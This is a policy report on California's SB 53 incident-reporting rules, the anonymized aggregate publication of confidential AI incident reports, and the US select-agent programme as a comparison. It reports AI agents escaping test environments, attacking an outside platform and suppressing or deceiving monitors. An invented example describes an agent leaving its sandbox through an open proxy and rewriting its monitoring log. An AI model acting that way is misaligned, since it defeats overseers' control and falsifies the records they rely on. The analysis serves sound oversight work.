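# Anonymized aggregate publication of confidential frontier AI incident and risk reports

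## What is reported in confidence and how it can be made public

In anonymized aggregate publication, a government takes reports that companies have made in confidence, removes the companies' names, combines the reports and publishes the result. The practice is new in artificial intelligence. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers of the most powerful AI models to report certain serious incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES). OES must also write a yearly report on those incidents without naming the developers. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's register of agency reports (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). The law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer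 and colleagues, 2026).

### The three confidential submissions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but only large frontier developers must also send the state their risk assessments. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later training to adjust the model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

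The incident reports concern what the law calls a critical safety incident, which means any of four things:

1. Someone without authorization gets at, alters or steals a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine what it does), and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes to pass and does harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
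4. A model deceives its own developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This has to happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

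A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents through the same confidential portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to.

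Only the fourth definition can cover an event in which nobody comes to harm, and it requires deception. When OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share software, the state's position was that the breach did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The threshold may change, as Governor Gavin Newsom's recommendations of 18 November include wider incident reporting (Random Lengths News, 2026, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*). OpenAI had asked in August for amendments to expand the law's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

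The second kind of submission is the internal-use risk summary. A large frontier developer summarizes for OES any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its own models inside the company, which may be models that nobody outside has seen. It does this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives OES in writing. OES must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. A count of these summaries is harder to interpret than a count of incident reports, because a summary gives a company's judgement of what might happen rather than a description of something that did.

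The third kind of report comes from employees. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against "covered employees" who tell the state attorney general or a federal authority that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public, or that it has broken the act. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that this leaves out contractors, consultants, external auditors and all employees whose work does not directly address these risks. The attorney general writes a separate yearly summary of these reports, in which the employee's identity most needs protection.

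### Why the submissions are secret, and who would like to read them

SB 53 exempts all three from California's Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot obtain them through a records request. The state constitution requires the legislature to justify any such limit, and the legislature's stated reason was that the documents may hold information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". This reason has some merit, because an account of how an agent got out of its test environment can also show some readers how to reproduce the escape. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, distinguish safety hazards, where sharing is critical to learning, from security vulnerabilities, where sharing carries its own risks. They concede that one AI incident can involve both.

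Developers have their own reasons for wanting confidentiality. A full report may describe how a company trains or monitors an unreleased model, which would interest its competitors. Companies already redact what they publish about their models on trade secrecy grounds, which CalMatters (2025) calls a common way to avoid sharing information.

People and companies in the industries that Wei and Heim reviewed also commonly gave legal uncertainty and fear of liability as top reasons for not reporting. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law protected their reports from discovery, the process by which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. Companies that expect their records to be used in court may also keep fewer of them.

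In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents, alleging a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The complaint relies in part on the company's admission to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this figure was higher than anything OpenAI had disclosed publicly. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The case supports both sides of the argument over confidentiality, since developers' lawyers will conclude that what a company tells the state can be used as evidence against it, and the public will conclude that the state knew something about the scale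 of the problem that nobody else did. SB 53's confidentiality provisions will do little to reassure those lawyers, because they keep reports from the public but not from the people who enforce the law. Only the attorney general can sue for the act's penalties, and the act allows him to pass incident reports to other agencies, which implies that he has them.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned and the legislature cited when it passed SB 53, makes the general case for telling the public. It argues that companies that research the effects of their own technology come to know far more about them than anyone else. As a precedent, it cites energy companies, which did not fully share their insights into climate effects with policymakers or the public. It adds that citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to notice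 technological harm, especially where government resources are limited, and concludes that policy should often favour disclosure to the public. But it acknowledges that security and competition are reasons against public disclosure, and that a government agency or a certified auditor is sometimes the right audience.

Lawmakers are also among the readers of what is published, and they face what Singer and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma": regulating too early may entrench bad policy, but waiting too long may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease this by producing evidence, but how far it can do so depends on how much of that evidence OES shares.

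### Learning and accountability

People want incident reports for two purposes. The first is learning how failures happen so that the same company, or another one, can prevent the next. The second is accountability, which means establishing who was responsible for a failure and making them correct it or face consequences.

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries and found that systems with both goals are rare, because the goals often call for opposite designs. A voluntary scheme, for example, will collect few reports if the regulator fines companies for what they disclose. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines, deals with this problem by having NASA run its best-known voluntary reporting system. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, removes identifying details from the reports, and the FAA cannot use them for enforcement, with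 some exceptions.

The two purposes also require different facts. An engineer at a rival company who wants to avoid the same accident needs to know its cause and what fixed it, but not which company had it. Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, are also useful to her because they are much more common than harmful incidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. A court, customer or legislator judging a company's conduct first needs the company's name, then the date, because the judgment depends heavily on what the company knew and when.

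SB 53 combines features of reporting systems designed for accountability and those designed for learning. As in an accountability system, reporting is compulsory, and a large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But reports are filed confidentially and summarized without names, which looks much more like a system for learning.

### One incident at four levels of publication

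Anonymizing a report means removing the name and other direct identifiers of the firm that made it. Aggregating reports means combining them across incidents or firms, so that the reader sees totals or common patterns and no single case. A publisher can do either without the other. For example, "Company X had three incidents" is aggregated but not anonymized. A de-identified case report describes one incident without the details that would identify the reporter or the firm, which can include a date or a product feature as well as a name. Re-identification is working out which firm an anonymized item concerns by combining it with other information. Anonymous reporting is different, because even the recipient does not know who filed the report, whereas OES knows which developer sent each one.

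Suppose an invented company, Larkmoor, has an unreleased model called L-4. On 9 March, a coding agent running on L-4 is repairing software for Larkmoor's engineers inside a test environment that is supposed to have no internet access. It needs a missing file. The environment has a proxy, a relay that should fetch only approved software packages, but an engineer has left it open to any address. The agent uses the proxy to reach a university server, runs code there and gets the file. It then rewrites the log that Larkmoor's monitoring software reads, so that the connection looks like a routine download. Another engineer spots the mismatch eleven hours later. Nobody is hurt and the server is undamaged.

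Without the rewritten log, this would be a near miss that Larkmoor would not have to report under SB 53. But Larkmoor decides that a model able to hide its own escape shows materially increased catastrophic risk, so it files a report. (Another company could decide otherwise from the same log.) The state might then publish the incident in any of four forms.

| Level of publication | What the public reads | What is lost |
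|---|---|---|
| Named report | "On 9 March an agent running on Larkmoor's model L-4 left its test environment through a misconfigured proxy, ran code on a university's server and falsified the monitoring log. Larkmoor has restricted the proxy and moved the log to a machine the agent cannot write to." | Nothing, unless someone redacts it |
| De-identified case report | "Early in the year, a coding agent in internal use at a frontier developer left its test environment through a misconfigured proxy, ran code on an outside server and falsified the monitoring log. The developer restricted the proxy and moved the log out of the agent's reach." | Firm, model, exact date |
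| Entry in a category table | "Model deceived its developer; internal use; cause: configuration error. Incidents: 3" | Firm, model, date within the year, remedy, and all of the cause except its label |
| One unit in an annual total | "Critical safety incidents: 7" | Firm, model, date within the year, cause, remedy, and even the type of incident |

The facts needed for accountability are lost first. At the second level, a reader can no longer find out whether Larkmoor had promised to keep its agents contained, or how many earlier escapes it had had. Most of what another developer could learn from remains, including the fact that an agent could write to the log its own monitor relied on. At the third level, that fact is reduced to "configuration error", which is little help to an engineer who presumably checks her configurations already. The total can be compared only with next year's total,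 and only if companies report as readily in both years.

Re-identification also becomes a practical worry at the second level. Suppose the university had posted a notice in March saying that an agent from Larkmoor's network had run code on its server. Anyone who compared the notice with the case report would know whose proxy it was. An editor at OES could guard against this by leaving the outside server or the proxy out of the account, but each omission would remove some of what made the case worth publishing.

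A state also can't publish information it hasn't collected. SB 53 lists four things that the incident form must include: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The list doesn't include the cause or the remedy. Larkmoor may well not know the cause within 15 days, and although the law lets it amend its report later, that provision doesn't require it to.

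## What the laws require to be published

SB 53 devotes only three sentences to OES's yearly report, which must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about critical safety incidents. These sentences form subdivision (g) of section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces as codified. How much the report can contain depends largely on the earlier subdivisions, which cover the reporting of incidents by developers and their review by OES.

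### How an incident gets into the annual report

A developer has 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it, but the act does not define discovery. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, advises them to write their own definition. Larkmoor, the invented company whose agent falsified a log, could date its discovery from when its engineer spotted the mismatch, or it could argue that discovery came only weeks later, when its lawyers concluded that the event met the legal definition of a critical safety incident.

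The law also leaves unclear whether a company that warns the police of imminent danger under the 24-hour rule must still report the incident to OES. The 24-hour rule lets the company warn the police instead of OES, and the 15-day rule is "subject to" the 24-hour rule. The sensible reading is that the company must still report to OES, since otherwise the most dangerous incidents would be missing from OES's files.

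OES can use the four items required on the incident form to count incidents by month, by the part of the definition they fall under, and by whether the model was in internal use. It would have to extract anything else, including the cause, from the description. It could also ask developers for more, since the act sets only a minimum for the form. OES offered only contact details in early 2026, according to Mondaq, and the reporting portal came later.

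OES must review the incident reports that developers send, but it does not have to review reports from the public. Each annual report covers only incidents that OES has reviewed since the last one, and the act neither defines a review nor sets a deadline for it. An incident that a developer reports in December could easily miss the January report and wait another year, and one reported only by someone outside the company may never appear. Suppose Larkmoor had decided that its incident did not qualify, and the university whose server the agent used had reported it instead. OES could leave the university's report unread, even though it would be the only check on Larkmoor's decision.

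The total could also rise or fall for reasons unrelated to safety. The act encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold, and these would raise the total unless OES counted them separately. A federal rule could lower the total. OES may designate a federal reporting law or guidance document as equivalent to its own, and a developer that chooses to follow the federal rule then also complies with the California section. Because the federal rule need not involve any report to California, OES might not learn of some incidents it has to summarize.

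### What OES has to leave out

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the whole act, defines twelve terms but not "anonymized" or "aggregated". It sets no minimum contents for the annual report, although it lists seven things that a report on a public computing cluster must cover. A single sentence giving the number of incidents in the year would arguably comply.

Two of the four levels of publication in the Larkmoor example, the category table and the annual total, plainly fit the wording. A de-identified case report is harder to defend because it is anonymized but not aggregated. OES might publish a few case reports beside its totals and argue that the report as a whole still contains aggregated information. If OES reviews only one incident in a year, it will have no others to combine with it.

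OES must also omit from the annual report anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, and anything that another law prohibits it from disclosing. This is stricter than the rule for passing incident reports to other officials, which only requires the attorney general and OES to "strongly consider" much the same risks. In the annual report, OES must omit any detail that would compromise a trade secret, however much the public would gain from reading it.

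The act also does not require OES to disclose that it has left something out. By contrast, a developer that redacts a safety document it must publish has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. If the first OES report gives no causes, readers will be unable to tell whether OES withheld them or never had them.

Subdivision (g) concerns incidents, and no other part of SB 53 requires the state to publish anything about the internal-use risk summaries, even how many it received. The public learns more about released models, because a large frontier developer that deploys a new model must publish, under its own name, summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. While the company keeps the model for its own staff, the summary of its assessment goes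 only to OES. Pooling the summaries would be one way to tell the public something about this period of internal use, if risk assessments can be pooled.

### Whether the public will be able to read the report

SB 53 does not require OES to publish its report. OES must "produce" the report and "transmit" it to the Legislature and the governor, whereas developers must "clearly and conspicuously publish" their safety frameworks on their websites. OES must follow section 9795 of the Government Code, the state's general rule for delivering agency reports to lawmakers, when it sends the report to the Legislature.

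In practice the report will probably become public. The exemption from the Public Records Act covers the confidential submissions but not OES's annual report, so a journalist who asked for the report should be able to get it. The State of California's register of agency reports also has columns for each report's title and web link, and the California State Assembly (2026) publicly lists the agency reports it receives. In May 2026, for example, its list included a Government Operations Agency report on trials of generative AI, with the date, the law that called for it and the committee that received it. Lawmakers designed the OES report to inform the public, so it would be odd if it stayed in a committee's files, but some doubt remains because the law doesn't explicitly require anyone to post it.

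The due date is also slightly uncertain. The Department of Technology must assess the act's definitions "on or before" 1 January 2027, but OES must produce its report "beginning" on that date, which could mean at some point in 2027. The state's register lists 1 January as the deadline. It showed no report filed by early August 2026, and in May the OES page on the act had neither a report nor a template for one. Developers filing in the first year therefore had little information about how OES would present their incidents.

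The attorney general's report on what covered employees disclose has nearly the same wording and the same recipients, but he must also leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. His report, too, covers only the reports he has reviewed, and SB 53 does not require him to review any. Employees may take their concerns to a federal authority instead, and those disclosures need not reach his office.

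### How the clauses took shape in 2025

The public summary was a late addition to the bill. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes a version that had developers report incidents to the attorney general but did not require a public summary. The committee proposed that the attorney general "publish an annual, anonymized, and aggregated summary of all critical incident and whistleblower reports". The act as passed splits that summary between two offices, limits it to reviewed reports, and has the offices transmit their summaries instead of publishing them.

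The committee's analysis for 11 September, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists changes made to the bill "to address opposition concerns", several of which affected what developers would have to report and what the public could find out. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups would oppose it unless lawmakers amended it. Anthropic, which would have to comply with the bill, supported it.

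| Provision | Bill in July 2025, with the committee's amendments | Act as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney general | OES |
| Yearly summary | One, covering incident and employee reports | Two: OES on incidents, the attorney general on employee reports |
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights | Always an incident | An incident only if death or bodily injury results |
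| Loss of control of a model | An incident if it causes death, bodily injury, or damage to money or property rights | An incident only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Model deceives its developer to get round controls | An incident unless it happens in a test designed to provoke this | As before, but it must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Developer publishes them on its website, with redactions | Developer sends a confidential summary to OES |

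The last row shows the largest loss to the public. In July the bill would have had each company publish assessments of its internal models on its website, under its own name. By September the state would instead receive summaries in confidence. Lawmakers chose anonymized aggregate publication for incidents but did not extend it to these assessments.

Moving incident reports from the attorney general to OES had the advantage of partly separating the office that receives reports from the office that sues, much as the FAA does by having NASA run its voluntary reporting scheme. The separation is limited, because the attorney general can apparently still see the reports. The move also made it harder to compare employees' reports with developers' reports. A single office with both sets could have stated how many of the incidents that employees described had never been reported by their employers.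 With two offices each publishing anonymized totals, a reader cannot tell whether an employee's complaint and a developer's report concern the same event.

Lawmakers did widen the definition in one way, by lowering the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. But the harm must now arise from a single incident, whereas the July version also counted a "scheme, or course of conduct". A series of smaller attacks by the same model could therefore have counted under the July version but might not now.

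The narrowing also left the act with two definitions of a critical safety incident. The definition in the chapter that protects employees includes unauthorized access to a model's weights that damages property, even if nobody is hurt, and it extends to foundation models below the computing threshold. An engineer could therefore be responsible for assessing the risk of an event that is a critical safety incident under the employee protections but that her employer would not have to report.

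### Whether the 2026 escapes were reportable

The state's view that the attack on Hugging Face was not reportable is easy to accept under most of the definition. Two of the four categories, stolen weights and loss of control, require death or bodily injury, and the attack involved neither.

The category for a catastrophic risk that comes to pass is less clear. An AI agent had carried out a cyberattack on its own, which is one of the routes to catastrophe that the act describes. But the act's definition of catastrophic risk also sets a minimum scale of casualties or property damage. Read strictly, the category covers only harm that reaches that scale. A looser reading would also cover smaller harm from the kind of event that could foreseeably have reached it. The state evidently prefers the strict reading, so the category is useful mainly for recording disasters that are already widely known.

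The remaining category is deception of the developer, which counts even if it harms no one. The attack took place during testing, but the exemption covers only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". A test of an agent's hacking skill, for instance, is not designed to find out whether the agent will deceive the company running it. It is harder to establish that the model used deception against its developer and that it did so in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Breaking out of a test environment through an unknown flaw could defeat the developer's controls without deceiving anyone.

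Other events at OpenAI come closer. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the attorney general's complaint, which alleges that the company's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". According to the complaint, OpenAI itself reported in early October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An agent that suppresses an alert so that its overseers believe nothing has happened is arguably deceiving them. OpenAI would still have had to judge whether the behaviour showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. The act gives no test for this, so a developer that prefers not to report could easily conclude that it did not.

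The attorney general has instead sued over these events, and neither CBS News nor the Associated Press mentions a claim under SB 53 in its report on the lawsuit. If the state takes the same view of OpenAI's other incidents as it does of the Hugging Face attack, the first annual report could contain very few or no critical safety incidents for a year in which the attorney general counted 80 incidents at a single company. That number would be accurate under the act's definition, but readers who did not know the definition would badly misunderstand it.

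The July 2025 wording would probably have produced a different result. Under it, loss of control counted if it damaged "rights in money or property", and a company whose servers an agent had broken into could probably have shown some financial loss. Deception counted even without proof that it increased catastrophic risk. Lawmakers narrowed the definition before the 2026 incidents occurred, removing the parts most likely to have covered them.

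### What California may change

Governor Newsom of California responded to the escapes in September 2026 with *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), whose recitals describe AI agents working, "at times independently and at times collectively", to defeat their developers' security protocols. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, the order directed state agencies to recommend by 16 November how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents". TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports that the proposals under consideration included changing the definition of a critical safety incident to cover cases like the Hugging Face attack.

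The Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in consultation with OES and four outside experts. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces recommendations to expand incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. The report also recommends protecting contractors and former employees who report dangers. Contractors lost that protection in the 2025 amendments, and restoring it would give the attorney general more reports to summarize.

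Most of these changes would give more information to the state but not to the public. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency, describes a plan for licensed verifiers to test developers' models and give regulators their unredacted findings. None of the recommendations Jefferson Public Radio lists would change OES's annual report. One could still help engineers at other companies, because it would require OES to investigate after each emergency shutdown, identify the lessons and update its safety guidance. Guidance on what went wrong would be more useful to them than a total, but the state would first have to shut something down, which it may never do.

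A wider definition would still change the annual report indirectly. OES can't say much about two incidents without making them identifiable, but with several dozen it could group them by cause or by the control that failed. The shorter deadline might make this harder, since a company that has to report within 48 hours often won't know the cause yet. If the Legislature adopts that deadline, it would help to require the follow-up report, now optional, once the company has finished investigating.

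The recommendations are not binding, and legislators can introduce bills only when they return to Sacramento on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "full incident reporting" into law. Any new definition will almost certainly come too late for the report due on 1 January, which will use the narrower 2025 definition. A wider definition would raise the count in later reports even if the number of incidents stayed the same, so comparisons with the January report would need to allow for the change.

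### New York, Illinois and the European Union

CalMatters describes the laws in New York and Illinois as similar to California's, but laws that place similar reporting duties on developers may not place similar publication duties on the state. In early July 2025, SB 53 itself required developers to report but did not require the state to publish. If a developer had to report the same incident in California and in a state that published individual cases, California's practice of publishing only totals would do little to keep the incident confidential.

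The European Union's AI Act relies more heavily on confidentiality. Article 55, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. It places the information they send under the confidentiality rules in Article 78. Neither article requires the AI Office to publish a yearly incident summary, so even the three sentences in California's law require more of the regulator on this point.

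## The case for publishing only totals

Before lawmakers can decide what to do about serious AI incidents, they need to know whether such incidents happen and whether they are becoming more common. The main argument for publishing only totals is that a yearly total can tell them this without showing anyone how to repeat an incident. Most of this argument comes from SB 53's findings and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, although neither concludes that the public should get only totals.

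### What a total is for

SB 53 opens with the Legislature's reasons for passing it, which AGORA reproduces. The Legislature wanted timely incident reports so that the government could "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when dangerous capabilities emerge. It also wanted a law that would "alert policymakers and the public to serious risks and harms". Only the people responding to an incident need its details, and much less is enough to alert everyone else. A legislator deciding whether to pay for AI inspectors doesn't need the story of Larkmoor's proxy, but she does need to know whether California had two incidents of that kind last year or forty, and how many it had the year before.

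*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also treats incident reporting as a way to find out whether the state needs new rules, calling it a critical first step towards weighing the costs and benefits of regulation with data. It recommends starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because systems with overly broad criteria have sometimes collected so many reports that the important ones got lost. The agency would then periodically review the reports in aggregate and change the criteria where necessary. A yearly total suits this plan because it gives lawmakers a regular occasion to ask whether the definition covers the right harms. If the total were zero, though, they could not tell from it what the definition had missed.

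The same paper predicts that pooled reports will reveal weaknesses that several companies share. Suppose five developers each report that an agent altered the log its monitor reads. Each may treat its own case as an isolated mistake, but OES would see all five. If OES published the line "model altered its own monitoring log: 5 incidents", every other developer would know what to check, and no reader would learn how any of the agents did it. This is about the most a total can do, and it requires OES to choose a narrow enough category. Readers would not see the pattern if OES counted the same incidents under "configuration error".

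### What the details could cost

The Legislature justified secrecy on grounds of public safety. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives a technical reason to take this seriously, which is that weaknesses often carry over from one AI model to another. For example, jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards) written for one language model have worked on many others. A full account of one developer's incident could therefore help someone attack competitors' models, which may still have the same flaw. The report recommends that companies able to fix a vulnerability be warned before anyone publishes the specifics.

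But this is a better argument for delay and careful editing than for never publishing details. The authors also thought that general details of a risk could safely be published, especially once someone had demonstrated the risk in another model, and they warned that "security through obscurity" will not work for AI. Anyone who defends totals on security grounds alone has to show that an edited account, published months later, would still be dangerous. That is plausible if a model gave expert help with a biological weapon, but much less so if an engineer left a proxy open by mistake.

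Trade secrets raise a similar problem. The authors saw little risk in giving sensitive commercial information to a government that can keep it secure, which is a good reason for confidential reporting. They also saw little harm in publishing what a developer's competitors already know. Larkmoor could fairly object to publishing a description of how it monitors L-4, but it would have a weaker case against telling the public that an agent had reached a university's server.

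The remaining argument is that companies will report more frankly if only totals are published. The California Report makes this argument in part, though SB 53's findings do not. The report notes that some systems accept confidential or anonymous reports to encourage reporting, and that compliance can be low even when reporting is compulsory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. Underreporting is likely to be worse in AI, where often only the developer knows what happened inside its own systems. The developer also judges whether a deception is serious enough to report, and has a reason to decide that it is not if it expects the incident to appear in the press. Experience in other industries can test this prediction about how companies behave.

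The authors suggested that an agency could have the authority to share anonymized findings with other developers who would benefit, and did not recommend publishing totals alone. The government would hold the full reports, engineers at other companies would get the lessons, and the public could get a summary. Sharing findings with developers makes the case for publishing only totals much stronger, because the engineers who most need the details would still receive them. SB 53 provides for passing incident reports to other parts of government but does not mention sharing them with other developers.

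### How the United States reports on dangerous pathogens

The Federal Select Agent Program is the closest working model to California's. It regulates American laboratories that hold "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin, that could severely threaten people, animals or crops. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) run it together. Laboratories must report thefts, losses and releases. Their reports are secret by law, but the program publishes yearly totals.

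A 2002 bioterrorism law, now in the U.S. Code as *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, requires this secrecy. It forbids the agencies to disclose any notice of a theft, loss or release under the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public records law. It does not restrict "summary or statistical information" about registered laboratories and inspections, and it does not authorize the agencies to withhold anything from Congress. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *42 CFR 73.19* requires laboratories to submit much more after a release than SB 53's four items.

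| Who receives it | What they receive |
|---|---|
| The regulator | An immediate notice, then a form within seven days. The laboratory must give the agent and strain, the quantity, the building and room, the time and duration, the number of people potentially exposed, the hazards and the response |
| Two congressional committees | A yearly summary of the number and nature of the notices, what the regulator did about them, and any gaps in safety practice. If the laboratory is a federal one, the committees also learn its name and the circumstances within 72 hours |
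| The public | A yearly report with totals for thefts, losses, releases, inspections and sanctions, and no laboratory names |

In 2022 Congress expanded the yearly summary it receives, which until then had to cover only the number and nature of the notices. California could likewise require OES to describe what it did about the incidents and what remains unsolved, without reducing any developer's confidentiality.

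The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) published its tenth public report in September, covering 2024. It lists nine losses, 273 releases and no thefts across laboratories of all kinds. A "release" includes cases where a worker was exposed, for example through a needlestick, and cases where an agent got past the main barriers containing it. Laboratories provided 945 people with health services, from symptom monitoring to antibiotics, and nobody fell ill. One laboratory recovered the material it had reported lost, and the other eight losses were record-keeping problems.

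The breakdown is more useful than the total. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, only 83 of the 273 releases came from registered laboratories. The other 190 came from unregistered ones, such as clinical laboratories that handled a patient's specimen before they knew what was in it. Those 190 releases accounted for 876 of the 945 people. A reader who saw only the total could easily blame the laboratories that study these pathogens for accidents that mostly happened elsewhere.

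The totals also allow comparison over time. In 2019 the program received 219 reports of releases and 13 of losses, according to Judicial Watch's *Records Reveal Safety Lapses, Violations at US Labs*, which draws on the program's reports to Congress. Reported releases were about a quarter higher in 2024. A legislator who noticed the rise would know to ask about it, as the case for totals promises, but she would need more than the totals to learn whether laboratories had become more careless or just better at reporting.

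The public report on 2024 lists ways a release can happen, such as animal bites and failed protective equipment, but does not give the number of releases from each. One of the reports to Congress that Judicial Watch obtained does give counts by cause. It attributes 138 releases to people handling agents outside a safety cabinet or similar equipment, 22 to failures of protective equipment and 10 to needlesticks and similar exposures, with smaller numbers for spills, mechanical failures, escaped animals and bites. A laboratory manager could act on that table, and it identifies no laboratory, so the program could evidently publish more than it does while still publishing only totals.

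Definitions also limit what the reassuring totals mean. The program states that no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents in regulated laboratories since it began in 2003. But 13News Now's *Inside America's secretive biolabs*, which relays a 2015 USA TODAY Network investigation, describes two deaths from laboratory infections. A University of Chicago scientist died in 2009 from a weakened strain of plague, and a San Francisco researcher died in 2012 from a bacterium that is not on the select agent list. The program can exclude weakened strains from its rules, which is presumably why the Chicago death does not count either. Its statement can be accurate and still mislead readers who assume it covers laboratories in general.

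Readers of the totals also cannot tell which laboratories never report anything. CDC can, and according to HHS OIG's *Entities' Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018), it worried that some of the laboratories with no reports for several years were failing to report incidents and might pose more risk than those that reported regularly. APHIS, the USDA service that helps run the program, nonetheless concluded from the 2024 data that registered laboratories comply with the rules overall, a conclusion the public cannot check from the totals.

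### The dispute over laboratory names

Some totals available before the program began publishing its own yearly report did not satisfy everyone. They showed about 1,500 incidents from 2006 through 2013, with 15 laboratory infections, according to 13News Now. Reporters wanted to know which laboratories had repeatedly failed. CDC told them it had referred 79 laboratories for possible enforcement since 2003, that 19 had paid fines totalling more than $2.4 million, and that two had been removed from the program. It would not name any of them, even those two. USDA released a spreadsheet of its enforcement actions with nearly everything blacked out, including the dates. Both agencies said the 2002 law required them to withhold this information.

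They did not apply the rule evenly. After news reports revealed that a dangerous bacterium had escaped from a laboratory at the Tulane National Primate Research Center, CDC publicly announced that it had suspended the center. CDC said it balances the public's right to transparency against the risk that someone might use the information to threaten public health or security. The approach is defensible, but it meant that CDC mainly named labs the public already knew about.

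In January 2016 the Civil Beat Law Center for the Public Interest sued for an inspection report on a University of Hawaii laboratory. Its lawyer, Brian Black, argued that CDC's secrecy went well beyond what Congress had intended, according to Honolulu Civil Beat's *CDC Secrecy Over UH Biolab Safety Failures Challenged In Court* (2016). The law's wording partly supports him. It bans the release of incident notices without exception, but it lets an agency withhold a laboratory's identity from an inspection report only if the agency determines that disclosure would endanger public health or safety. SB 53's exemption for incident reports resembles the absolute ban, since nobody has to show that releasing a particular report would do harm.

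CDC also had its own interest in secrecy. The Washington Times (2016) reported USA TODAY's finding that CDC's own laboratories had faced secret enforcement actions six times. Richard Ebright, a biosafety expert at Rutgers University, said there was no security reason to withhold the names of suspended laboratories. OES does not have this interest, because it does not develop frontier models and has no incidents of its own to hide.

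The program released its first public annual report that June, covering 2015. CDC's *Federal Select Agent Program first annual report released* (2016) attributes the report to an internal review and a federal committee's recommendations, and presents it as a commitment to "responsibly sharing data". The annual report gave the public regular figures on inspections, compliance and incidents, but not the names the critics had asked for. The program had already been reporting to Congress for years. CDC (2017) later released 38 pages of those reports, in full or in part, to a requester. The earliest covered incidents from 2003.

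The reason for hiding laboratories' names applies only weakly to AI. A thief could use a list of which laboratories hold which pathogens to choose a target, and many of the 230 registered laboratories are not widely known. The companies that build the most powerful AI models are already well known. Naming a developer with poor security could still encourage someone to try to steal its model's weights, but for most incidents the dangerous part is the method, which an editor can remove from a report while leaving the company's name in.

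### Telecom failures in Europe and cyberattacks in the United States

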